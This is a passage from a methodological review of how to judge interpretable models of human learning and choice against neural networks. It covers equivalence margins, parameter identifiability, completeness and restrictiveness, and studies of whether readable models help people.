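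Matching a pattern is strong evidence only if a wrong model would be unlikely to match it. A model that learns nothing and repeats its last choice with probability 0.855, whatever the reward, also produces runs of 6.9 choices on average. The effect of rising rewards is a better test, because models based on running averages predict the opposite effect.

In these two studies, the models that predicted better also behaved more like people. Simulations are more useful when two models have the same score, because the models may still produce different behaviour.

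### How secure the tie is

Eckstein and colleagues conclude that Memory-ANN captured everything systematic in the data that an RNN can capture. Their evidence is a paired t-test on the 413 test blocks, with p = 0.75. They set no equivalence margin and ran no equivalence test, so the non-significant result alone doesn't show that the two models perform equally well. The test also treats the blocks as independent, although the 86 people contributed nearly five blocks each on average.

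Their published figures still limit how large the gap could be. Both scores round to 68.3%, so the measured gap is less than 0.1 points. The t value is 0.32, so the standard error is at most about 0.32 points, assuming the test used these percentages. In the worst case, all of a person's blocks show the same gap, and the standard error rises by a factor of √(413/86), or 2.2. The 90% confidence interval would then extend to about 1.3 points.

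Memory-ANN therefore scores within 1.3 points of the RNN, closing most of the 7.7-point gap between Best RL and the RNN. But a researcher who treats models as equal only when they differ by no more than half a point could not be sure that Memory-ANN matches the RNN.

This calculation treats the trained networks as fixed and applies only to this amount of training data. The RNN's advantage over Best RL grew as Eckstein and colleagues added data, and with many more participants the RNN might also outperform Memory-ANN. LSTMs and transformers gave similar results to the plain RNN, which makes it less likely that the RNN's particular design limited its performance.

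Memory-ANN is also only partly readable. A person can read the restrictions in its architecture, such as the separation of rewards from choices, and each one is a claim about how people learn. Removing any one of them did not improve prediction, which supports those claims. But nobody can read a learning rule directly from the network's weights. The reward network has 32 hidden units, which by the published equations gives its recurrent layer 1,088 weights and biases. Eckstein and colleagues had to feed the network artificial inputs and alter its state to find out what it does.

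Their findings can be summarised as an S-shaped curve whose steepness depends on past rewards. But the 68.3% score is for the whole network, so the summary would need its own test, like the one Ji-An and colleagues ran on their drift rule.

The tie also doesn't show that the unrestricted RNN works the same way inside as the interpretable model. The RNN can freely mix information about rewards and choices, and it predicts equally well. The data give no reason to prefer the RNN's extra freedom, but they don't prove that people keep the two kinds of information apart.

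### One learning model with two sets of parameters

Two fits of the same equations can score equally well but have different parameter values. In *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues fitted reinforcement learning models to ten datasets from people and animals in two ways. One was Nelder–Mead, the usual method in psychology, which tries nearby parameter values without gradients. The other was a neural network trained to estimate the parameters. The two methods fitted the choices almost equally well but gave substantially different parameter values, a problem the researchers call parameter ambiguity.

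A likely cause is that parameters can compensate for one another. Suppose the values of A and B both start at zero and a person is rewarded for choosing A. In Q-learning, the log-odds of choosing A again are the learning rate α multiplied by the inverse temperature β. A learning rate of 0.3 with an inverse temperature of 3 gives 0.9, and so does a learning rate of 0.2 with an inverse temperature of 4.5. Both settings therefore give a 0.711 probability of choosing A again.

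After a second reward for A, the predictions are 0.822 and 0.835. If the first setting is correct, using the second raises the expected NLL on this trial by only about 0.0006. Even over 150 such trials, the choices would typically be 9% more probable under the first setting than under the second. Yet one learning rate is 50% higher than the other, and a psychologist might want to interpret that difference.

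*When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of non-identifiability. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if the available data do not determine it, as in the example above, and structurally non-identifiable if even perfect, noise-free data could not. For example, a model might include a parameter for how much a reward is worth to each person. If values start at zero, doubling this parameter and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so no number of trials can separate the effects of the two parameters.

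Exact ties can also occur across a range of parameter values. Under the ε-greedy rule, a model chooses the higher-valued option with a fixed probability, however small the difference in value. If a slightly different learning rate leaves the same option ahead on every trial, the score does not change. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (2026) fits such a model by trying a fixed grid of values, and warns that finding the best point on the grid does not prove that the estimate is unique.

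Predictive accuracy can't settle which of two tied estimates to use, so Xiong and colleagues compared the fitting methods in four other ways:

- how much worse the model predicted new data than the data used for fitting
- how much its predictions suffered when they changed the parameters slightly
- how well the method recovered known parameters from small simulated datasets
- how similar the estimates were when the same person did the task again

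The neural network did better than Nelder–Mead on all four. Repeated measurements matter especially if a researcher wants to treat a learning rate as a trait of a person. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* compared three fitting methods on a reversal task that people completed twice. The table gives the intraclass correlation for one of its models. A value of 1 means the estimates agreed perfectly across sessions, and a value near 0 means they reflected almost no stable differences between people.

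| Fitting method | Temperature | Learning rate after gains | Learning rate after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Maximum a posteriori | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

Maximum likelihood uses only the person's own choices. The other two methods also use information about which values are plausible, which hierarchical Bayes estimates from the whole group. A researcher using maximum likelihood would conclude that the temperature reflects nothing lasting about a person, while the hierarchical Bayes estimates suggest a moderately stable trait. No method gave a stable learning rate after gains. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* likewise found poor reliability with maximum likelihood, whereas another fitting method gave good to excellent reliability for every parameter of the best-fitting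 model.

A stable estimate can still be wrong, because the same bias may return in every session. A mechanism missing from the model can cause such a bias. Suppose a person always picks the better option except on every fourth trial, when they check the other one. Their choices aren't random, but Q-learning can't represent the schedule and treats the checks as noise. If the values differ by 0.4, a β of about 2.7 gives the better option a probability of 0.75, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the person chooses quite randomly.

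*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) raises this concern about the Horizon Task, which psychologists use to study exploration. The standard small model had a negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower is better) of 0.543, while seven neural networks had NLLs between 0.426 and 0.477, so some of what the small model counted as decision noise was probably predictable.

### Parameter recovery

Researchers can test whether a design and a fitting method are able to determine a model's parameters. They do this with artificial participants whose parameters they know:

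1. Choose parameter values in the range expected for real people.
2. Simulate choices from the model with those values, using the same task and number of trials as the experiment.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices.
4. Compare the estimates with the values chosen in the first step.

*Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* tested parameter recovery with 100 simulated datasets for each of its 28 participants. Most parameters of the main model were recovered well, including the conformity parameter, on which the paper's conclusions mostly rest. One temperature parameter was not recovered well. The paper suggests that people may have learned the behaviour of others too quickly for their choices to reveal it. In a competing model, two parameters were recovered relatively weakly.

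Researchers usually report the correlation between true and estimated values, which can hide a bias. If every estimate were half the true value, the correlation would still be perfect. Choosing too wide a range in the first step also tends to raise the correlation, because the simulated participants then differ more from one another than real people do.

Poor recovery is a good reason not to interpret a parameter, but good recovery shows only that the method would find the right value if people followed the model. Q-learning might easily pass a recovery test in the example of the person who checks the other option every fourth trial, because the simulated participants would all be Q-learners.

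Better experiments can improve parameter recovery. The two settings in the earlier example are hard to tell apart after a couple of rewards, but a run of unrewarded choices separates them because the chosen option's value shrinks by 30% per trial in one case and 20% in the other. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) reports an extreme case from research on students' learning. Its model's parameters can be recovered exactly under suitably designed conditions, but the estimates break down on ordinary observational records. The model predicts worse than deep knowledge tracing on all three datasets tested, and worse than Bayesian knowledge tracing on two. The paper's justification for the lower accuracy is that one can prove which observations would determine the model's parameters.

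*When Everyone Can Build a Model* points out that hybrid models need special care because a learned network can compensate for a wrong value in the equations around it, leaving the predictions almost unchanged. Memory-ANN combines a fixed forgetting equation with a network that sets the same values, so the network could compensate for a wrong forgetting rate. Eckstein and colleagues did check that their account of the network's memory was consistent across several training runs and that they could recover it from simulated data.

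### Model recovery

Model recovery tests whether a comparison can identify the model that generated the data. Researchers simulate choices from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to each simulated dataset, and count how often the model that generated the choices scores best. If Q-learning often scores best on choices generated by a model with richer memory, then its scoring best on real data is only weak evidence against richer memory.

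Eckstein and colleagues could generally identify which model had generated their simulated choices, because the less flexible models could not imitate the more flexible ones. A more flexible model can imitate a Q-learner, however, so with enough data the two should score almost equally on choices that a Q-learner generated.

This makes model recovery a useful check on a tie with real data. Suppose Q-learning and an RNN predict equally well in an experiment with 100 participants. A researcher could simulate 100 experiments of the same size in which people also remember individual rewards. If the RNN predicts better than Q-learning in 95 of them, the real tie is good evidence against a memory as strong as the simulated one. If it predicts better in only 40, the experiment was too small to reveal such a memory, so the tie doesn't show whether participants had one.

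*Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025) tests whether networks can recover the learning rule itself. In the task, a mouse turns a wheel to report whether a stimulus appeared on the left or the right. A simple equation gives the probability of each response, and a network learns how the weights in that equation change from trial to trial. When simulated mice followed a rule that used only the current trial, a network without memory recovered the rule's main features, with less error as the amount of data increased. When the rule also depended on earlier trials, the same network did not recover that dependence, but a recurrent network did.

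Fitting only the network without memory would have produced a smooth, readable but wrong learning rule. With data from real mice, the recurrent version best predicted the choices of unseen animals, and it showed larger changes after several rewarded trials in a row. The simulations make that finding more credible because they show that the method can detect such an effect. They also show a risk of pooling animals, because when simulated mice followed different rules, the fitted rule fell somewhere in between and may not have described any of them.

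Model recovery covers only the candidates the researcher includes, and it can't separate mechanisms that produce the same choices in the task. Separating them requires a new task in which their predictions differ, or another kind of measurement. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using brain recordings, since a model that contains values and prediction errors also predicts how these quantities change from trial to trial. Researchers can then compare two models with the same NLL by how well their internal variables match the recorded activity.

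## How large a gap has to be before it matters

With enough trials, a test can detect differences between models that are too small to matter. Suppose a network's negative log-likelihood is 0.01 nats per trial lower than a learning model's on 3,000 held-out trials. Log-likelihoods add up over trials, so the total difference is 30 nats, which makes the recorded choices e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times as probable under the network. But the typical choice is only about 1% more probable, because e⁰·⁰¹ is about 1.01. Over 150 trials, the same advantage per trial would total 1.5 nats and make the choices only about 4.5 times as probable.

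The total measures the strength of the evidence that the network predicts these choices better, and it grows with the number of trials. The average per trial measures the size of the difference. More data make the average more precise but not larger, so a margin should be defined on the average.

A difference can also be small in absolute terms but a large share of the improvement that is possible. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips and tested two theories of how people misjudge randomness. The theories predicted the last flip with a mean squared error of 0.249, compared with 0.250 for always giving heads a probability of one half. This improvement was statistically significant, but a table of what people did after each possible sequence of seven flips had an error of 0.243, so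 the theories achieved only about 15% of the possible improvement.

### Completeness

Kleinberg and colleagues call this share completeness. They point out that an accuracy of 55% would be remarkable for predicting share prices but terrible for predicting the movements of a planet. Completeness puts a model's error on a scale between two reference points:

completeness = (naive rule's error − model's error) / (naive rule's error − lowest achievable error)

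A model's completeness is 0% if it predicts no better than the naive rule, and 100% if no model could predict better from the same inputs.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, applied the measure to three problems:

- **Lotteries.** 179 students stated the sure sum that they considered as good as each of 50 gambles. The naive rule predicts the gamble's average payout.
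- **Games.** People chose one of three actions in a game they had not played before. The naive rule guesses at random.
- **Coin flips.** The task is to predict the eighth made-up flip from the first seven.

A lookup table with one row for each lottery, game or sequence gave an estimate of the lowest achievable error. For each item, the table predicted the average or most common response in the training data. This works because each item had many responses, about 164 for each sequence of seven flips.

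| Problem and theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Lotteries, cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games without an obviously bad action, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly attractive action, cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
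| Coin flips, Rabin's model | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.2441 | 10% |
| Coin flips, Rabin and Vayanos's model | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, makes large errors, but almost all of them come from differences between people who saw the same lottery. A better formula with the same inputs could therefore improve predictions only slightly. Larger improvements would need new inputs, such as how the same person valued other lotteries.

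By contrast, a simple rule did much better than the coin-flip theories. A table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59% of the possible improvement.

The two rows for games use the same theory. It is nearly complete for games in which one action has a much higher average payoff than the others against an opponent who plays at random, but clearly incomplete on the broader set of games. A completeness score therefore describes how well a theory does on a particular collection of situations, which the experimenter usually chooses.

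### Why the naive rule has to be stated

In a learning task, a recurrent network has to take the lookup table's place. In the four-option task of *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, the best Q-learning model scored 60.6% and the network 68.3%. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the learning model's completeness is

(60.6 − 25) / (68.3 − 25) = 82%

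But guessing is a very weak rule for this task, since people often repeat their last choice. Suppose a rule based only on this habit scored 50%, an invented figure. The learning model's completeness would then be 10.6 / 18.3, or 58%, even though neither model's predictions had changed. The 50% may be too low. Such a rule would score 56% for a person who repeats 85.5% of choices, which gives runs about as long as those in the data, and otherwise picks evenly among the other options.

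Completeness also depends on which score is used. These percentages are normalised likelihoods, and the same comparison in NLL gives 88% with guessing as the naive rule and 62% with the 50% rule. A paper that reports completeness therefore has to state both the naive rule and the score. For a theory of learning from reward, the most informative naive rule is probably one that includes habits but no learning, because completeness then measures what the learning equations add.

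Using a network as the benchmark also overstates completeness if the network scores below the noise ceiling. If the best possible score in this task were 72%, completeness would drop from 82% to 76%.

### Restrictiveness

A high completeness score is weak evidence for a theory that could have fitted almost any data, as Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure this flexibility with invented data:

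1. Generate many random datasets that obey a few basic rules. For lotteries, each stated value must lie between the smallest and largest prize, and a lottery that is better in every respect must receive a higher value.
2. Fit the model to each dataset and record the error that remains.
3. Divide the average of these errors by the naive rule's average error on the same datasets.

The result is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the model can fit every invented dataset perfectly and 1 if it fits them no better than the naive rule does.

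| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Lotteries, disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |
| Games, cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.99 | 44% |
| Games, one-step reasoning with noise | 1 | 0.97 | 73% |

Prospect theory's 95% completeness is less impressive because the theory would also have fitted most invented sets of values for these lotteries quite well. The one-step model of games can hardly fit invented data, so its 73% completeness is better evidence that it describes something real about how people play.

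Restrictiveness also depends on the experiment. These lotteries had two possible outcomes. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.57 for lotteries with three outcomes and to 0.83 for lotteries with six. A completeness of 95% on six-outcome lotteries would therefore support the theory much more strongly. Researchers can calculate restrictiveness before collecting any data.

A restrictive model that fits well is also more likely to hold in new situations, because it could not adapt as closely to the quirks of one dataset. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a test with models of risk preference. Flexible algorithms predicted better within a dataset, but the economic model predicted better when the training and test lotteries differed.

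Completeness and restrictiveness together can show whether an extra parameter is worth having. In prospect theory, one parameter sets how strongly people distort probabilities and another raises or lowers the whole distortion curve. Although each adds one to the parameter count, Fudenberg and colleagues found that the first greatly increases completeness and only modestly reduces restrictiveness, while the second only modestly increases completeness and greatly reduces restrictiveness.

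But the two measures don't always identify the same model as better, since the more complete model is often less restrictive. Combining them into one number can also mislead. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) compares the share of people whose choices a model explains with the share of random choices it explains, and warns against taking the ratio of the two. Suppose one model explains 60% of people and 20% of random choices, while another explains 5% and 0.5%. The second has the higher ratio, 10 against 3, although it fails for 95% of people. The first has the larger difference between the shares, 40 percentage points against 4.5.

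### Scoring a theory by how well it compresses the data

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, proposes a score that weighs fit against flexibility in the same unit. The idea is that a good theory allows a shorter description of the data. The length of that description, in nats, is

description length = −ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters) + complexity

To calculate the complexity, one finds the highest probability the model can give to each dataset the experiment could have produced, adds up these probabilities and takes the logarithm of the sum.

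An experiment with a single choice between A and B has two possible datasets. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.5 has a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a complexity of 0. A model that can give A any probability can fit either choice perfectly, so its sum is 2 and its complexity is 0.69. If the probability of A must lie between 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and the complexity is 0.26. The last two models both have one parameter, but the unrestricted one is more flexible.

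The more flexible of two models wins only if its advantage in fit is larger than the difference in complexity. Cueva illustrates this with simulated valuations of 50 lotteries under two theories with two parameters each. In expected utility, both parameters affect how quickly extra money loses its value, while in dual theory they change the distortion of probabilities in two distinct ways, so dual theory can produce a wider range of patterns. The complexity is 1.88 nats for expected utility and 5.12 for dual theory, so dual theory must fit better by more than 3.24 nats to win.

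This rule identified expected utility in 99% of the simulations where that theory had generated the data, compared with 68% for cross-validation and 48% for the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes both theories equally. All three methods almost always identified dual theory when it had generated the data.

The failure of cross-validation matters because most comparisons with recurrent networks rely on held-out scores. The data barely determined the two parameters of expected utility, so its predictions varied between training sets, and dual theory could predict better despite being wrong. The simpler theory can therefore score slightly worse on held-out data even when it is correct.

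In a reanalysis of the 179 students' lottery values, the compression score assigned 86 students to a model with one parameter for distorting probabilities. Cross-validation assigned only 26 to that model and 78 to the four-parameter version of prospect theory.

Complexity depends only on the model and the design, so a researcher can calculate beforehand how large an advantage the flexible model needs. It would be a mistake to use that figure as the margin, because the 3.24 nats amount to 0.065 per observation with 50 observations but only 0.001 with 3,000. In a large experiment, the flexible model can therefore win with a tiny advantage per trial. The compression score indicates which model the data support after allowing for flexibility, but the researcher still has to decide whether the difference is large enough to matter.

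The method also doesn't extend easily to recurrent networks. Nobody can fit a network to every possible sequence of 150 choices, and the standard approximation assumes that the data determine each parameter fairly well, which is rarely true of a network's weights.

### Where the gap lies

An average gap of 0.01 nats per trial can be spread across all trials or concentrated in a few. The network may give every choice about 1% more probability than the interpretable model does, perhaps because it has learned a slight preference for the left-hand button. Or the two models may predict equally well on 95% of trials, while the network leads by 0.20 nats on the other 5%, which means it gives those choices about 22% more probability. If those trials come just after the better option switches, a theory of how people adapt to change is failing on the trials it most needs to explain.

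The scientific importance of a gap therefore depends partly on where it occurs. The Moral Machine theory trailed its network by only 1.2 points, yet the comparison led Agrawal and colleagues to an exception for criminals that a new experiment confirmed. Liang describes two similar cases from economics:

- **New games.** One theory assumes that players choose whatever pays best on average against a random opponent. In the games where an algorithm predicted correctly and this theory did not, people were avoiding risky actions. After researchers added risk aversion, the theory matched the algorithm and also did well on new games.
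- **Repeated games.** A standard learning model was only about 30% complete. The algorithm's most important inputs revealed that players sorted their actions into two classes and avoided choosing from the same class again. Adding this one regularity was enough to match the best algorithm.

The second case shows that even a gap as large as 30% can have a simple cause, and does not necessarily mean that people's behaviour is too complicated for a readable model.

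Researchers can also look for situations where a theory fails. In the study that discovered the risk aversion, they also trained an algorithm to recognise games that the best-response theory predicts badly, then used it to find new ones. The theory did poorly on these games, although it had done very well on the games earlier experimenters had chosen. A small gap on a standard task may likewise mean only that the task contains few difficult situations.

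To check whether the gap is concentrated in a few kinds of trial, a researcher can list the kinds that the theory is meant to explain and report the gap in each. The researcher has to make the list before seeing the results, because among twenty kinds of trial one or two will probably show a sizeable gap by chance. Each kind also has fewer trials than the whole experiment, so the confidence interval for its gap will be wider.

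### A large gap that left the conclusion standing

The Horizon Task is an example of the reverse, a large gap that didn't overturn the theory's main claim. People choose between two slot machines with different average payoffs. In each game, the experimenter dictates the first four choices, and people then make either one or six free choices. Their first free choice is less predictable when five more will follow. Psychologists call this random exploration, because trying the apparently worse machine can help only if people have choices left in which to use what they learn.

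The standard model predicts the choice from the difference in average reward, a bonus for the less familiar machine and a preference for one side. It treats everything else as decision noise. That noise might be a pattern the model cannot represent, in which case the exploration would not be random. *Random Exploration is Random* tested this possibility with data from 1,392 people who played 169,376 games.

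The networks fitted much better than the standard model. The study measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's negative log-likelihood to that of a constant guess. The standard model scored 0.217, while seven networks that were also given the participant's identity scored between 0.312 and 0.385. The standard model therefore achieved 56% of the best network's improvement over a constant guess.

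The networks predicted the long games noticeably less well than the short ones, which suggests that the noise was not a hidden pattern.

| Models | Accuracy, one free choice | Accuracy, first of six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, same parameters for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 points |
| Networks without participant identity | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 points |
| Standard model, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 points |
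| Networks with participant identity | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 points |

The networks that had information about the participant predicted both kinds of game about two points better than the standard model, so the difference between the two kinds of game hardly changed. The conclusion that people choose less predictably when more choices remain therefore still held.

The two-point gain in accuracy is also modest next to the gain in pseudo-R². Some of that gain in pseudo-R² may come from better-calibrated confidence, since a model fitted separately to each person, with about 120 games on average, can become overconfident.

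Two of the study's further checks are less clear. In each participant's first game, accuracy differed between long and short games by 7.5 points for the networks and 11.3 for the standard model. The study presents the networks' smaller difference as a sign that they detected some structure in the long games. But the networks were less accurate than the standard model on both kinds of game, and their difference was smaller because they fell further behind it on the short ones.

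Predictions also improved over the six free choices, as one would expect if people explore less towards the end, but they were never as accurate as those for short games. This may be because the network made the later predictions without seeing what people had chosen and earned in the meantime.

The result doesn't prove that the remaining variability is random. Choices could depend on things nobody recorded, such as where people were looking, how alert they were or whether they were fidgeting, and no model can use that information.

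### Setting a margin for prediction

Tests of equivalence and non-inferiority need a margin, and the right margin depends on what the model is for. If people will use the predictions to make decisions, the margin can be based on the harm a wrong decision does. Suppose tutoring software decides 40 times a week whether a student needs more practice, and each wrong decision wastes two minutes. Each percentage point of accuracy then saves 0.8 minutes per student per week. A school willing to lose four minutes per student per week in exchange for a model that teachers can check should set the margin at 5 points.

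The score has to reflect those decisions. A margin in AUC would be unsuitable here because AUC measures only how the answers rank, while the software acts on whether a probability falls below a threshold.

### Setting a margin for testing a theory

The consequences of errors don't help set the margin when the aim is to find out how people learn. One alternative is to start from the smallest effect that would count against the theory. Suppose a rival theory includes a habit that raises the probability of repeating a choice from 0.60 to 0.65. A model that predicts 0.60 when the truth is 0.65 loses 0.0053 nats per trial. If the habit operates on one trial in five, the average loss is about 0.001 nats per trial. With a margin of 0.01, a theory could therefore pass even if it lacked this habit.

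For more complex mechanisms, a researcher can simulate people who have the rival mechanism at the weakest strength that would matter, fit the theory to their choices and measure how much accuracy it loses. That loss is the margin beyond which a gap matters. If it is too small for the experiment to detect, the researcher needs more participants or a task in which the rival theories differ more.

Without a specific rival, a researcher can use completeness to set the margin, for example by requiring the small model to achieve at least 90% of the network's improvement over a stated naive rule. In the four-option task, the small model could then trail the network by up to 4.3 points if the naive rule is guessing, or by up to 1.8 points if it is the invented rule that scores 50%. The Q-learning model fails under either rule because it trails by 7.7 points. Memory-ANN, the hybrid, would pass under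 both, since it trails by at most about 1.3 points.

Completeness is a ratio of two estimates, so its uncertainty is awkward to calculate directly. A simpler method is to take each participant's gap, subtract a tenth of the network's improvement for that participant over the naive rule, and test whether the average result is below zero.

### Setting a margin for comparing groups

When a study compares patients with healthy people, a mechanism missing from the small model is most misleading if it is stronger in one group, because fitting the model may then produce a difference in learning rates that doesn't exist. In Dezfouli and colleagues' data, for example, the LSTM's advantage over logistic regression was 0.059 nats larger for participants with bipolar disorder than for healthy ones. The margin should therefore apply to the difference between the groups' gaps as well as to the average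 gap.

Simulation can link that margin to the parameter of interest. Suppose a study is looking for a difference of 0.10 in learning rate and could tolerate a false difference of 0.02. The researcher simulates two groups with the same learning rate, then in one group strengthens a habit that the small model lacks until the fitted learning rates differ by 0.02. The margin is the resulting difference between the groups' gaps, say 0.008 nats. This margin accounts only for the habits that the researcher simulated, and a different habit could distort the learning rate more while changing the NLL less.

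## What interpretability is worth and whether compact models supply it

A margin limits how much accuracy a researcher will give up for a readable model, but the loss is only worth accepting if the model brings some benefit. Advocates usually say that a readable model helps people understand a process, find errors in the data or the model, compare individuals by their parameters, and predict behaviour in new conditions. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of the benefits depend on something other than readability.

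### Prediction in new conditions

Many economists expect a theory to predict better than a flexible algorithm when conditions change. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested this with data from 14 papers in which people stated the certain sum they valued as much as a lottery with two possible prizes. The data came from 44 groups of participants, 30 of them from one cross-country study, and each group supplied between 72 and 8,906 valuations.

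They compared two theories with two flexible algorithms. The theories were expected utility, with one parameter, and cumulative prospect theory, with up to four. The algorithms were a random forest and kernel regression, which relies mainly on similar lotteries in the training data. Neither algorithm was a recurrent network.

When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the models within the same group, both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error was slightly higher, averaging 1.06 times the forest's, while expected utility's averaged 1.21 times the forest's.

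They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the lowest error any model reached when fitted to the test group itself. For prospect theory, 90% of these ratios lay between 1.02 and 2.62, compared with 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's but rarely much lower.

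In the study of 30 countries, nearly all the groups valued the same 27 lotteries, and the theories and the algorithms had almost identical transfer errors. The algorithms did worse when the lotteries changed as well as the participants, so new participants alone do not explain why the forest lost its lead.

In a stylised example from the paper, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained on this case alone predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility theory, with its one parameter fitted to the same case, predicts about $10.80 for a lottery that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise. If people value that lottery at $11, the theory's prediction is too low by about $0.20 and the tree's by $8.

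Three of the groups had valued lotteries that offered the same two prizes and differed only in their probabilities. When the training data came from one of these groups, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times when the data came from another group. Training on three groups at once narrowed the difference between theories and algorithms. A network trained on many kinds of experiment might therefore lose less of its accuracy advantage than one trained on a single task.

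Liang cites a second study, in which economic models gave better recommendations about cash-transfer programmes in new places than black-box methods did, but Liang thinks more evidence is needed. For reward learning, a researcher could fit Q-learning and a recurrent network to a task with fixed reward probabilities, then test both on a task where the probabilities drift. Testing them on new participants in the same task would not show how they handle the kind of change that mattered for the lotteries.

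A model can also provide this benefit without anyone reading it. Prospect theory transfers well because its equations relate one lottery to another, and an unreadable program with the same structure would transfer just as well.

### What people do with a model they can read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, examined readability separately from accuracy. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Every version made the same predictions for the apartments, so the readable and unreadable models were equally accurate.

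People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions significantly more closely than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box. The first experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. On ordinary apartments, people in every condition would have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

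The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced, such as a one-bedroom with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the unusual layout.

| Participants | Change to the experiment | Did visible coefficients help people correct the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Original New York prices | No, people corrected it less |
| 750 | Prices scaled down to US levels | No, people corrected it less |
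| 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No significant difference |
| 800 | Some people received a warning about odd layouts | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. The effect of the warning supports this explanation.

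*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared an interpretable algorithm with an uninterpretable one in a field experiment at a large fashion company. According to MIT Sloan, employees overruled the interpretable one because they believed they understood how it worked. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, these overrides led to more stockouts and lower sales and revenue.

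Other evidence is more favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports preregistered studies in which people inspected manufactured products or medical cases with help from AI. Those who saw explanations made better decisions overall than those who used the same kind of AI without them. In the medical study, however, the explanations did not significantly raise the share of disease cases people detected. These studies added explanations to a complex model instead of replacing it with a simpler one, so they don't show that a simpler model would have helped.

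### Finding errors before anyone uses the model

Inspecting a model for faults is different from spotting a bad prediction while working through cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used inspection to choose the apartments with extra bathrooms. They could see from the coefficients where the model would fail, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. In Rudin's work on manhole fires, engineers similarly found faults in the data by reading a logistic regression. Researchers who model behaviour mostly do this kind of inspection, and these two examples are weak but encouraging evidence that readability helps.

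A controlled test would need a model with known faults. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) creates one by removing some of the training data from a model of bicycle demand. Participants then have to identify the ranges where its predictions differ most from those of a model trained on all the data. Researchers could test learning models in the same way by removing most trials that follow a long run of losses, then asking psychologists where the fitted model goes wrong.

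Some researchers prefer to keep an accurate black box and explain it afterwards. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable additive model. Predictors built from the black box's explanations came close to the black box, so the paper leans towards using an accurate model and explaining it.

The same paper describes a programming mistake that reversed every local explanation. The researchers caught it during development and now test for it automatically on a model whose behaviour they know. Rudin and colleagues warn about this kind of problem because, when a black box and its explanation conflict with common sense, users may not know which of them is wrong. A directly readable model avoids this confusion, but in this example its AUC would be 0.017 lower.

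### Understanding a process

These experiments measured understanding mainly by whether people could predict a model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that people could do well on such a test without understanding the model's rule. Its participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify short time series, which they could do by associating a highlighted shape with a class. More correct explanations did not necessarily improve their predictions.

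To help a psychologist understand the participants, a model has to be correct as well as readable. Q-learning is easy to read, since anyone can work out by hand how a reward changes the next choice. But a person who fully understands Q-learning may still be wrong about why people switch after a reward.

Researchers have also learned about behaviour from models they couldn't interpret. Liang describes a study in which an algorithm predicted from mugshots whether judges would detain defendants before trial. The researchers generated pairs of faces that differed mainly in the predicted chance of detention and asked people to describe the differences. They found that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed or had heavier faces.

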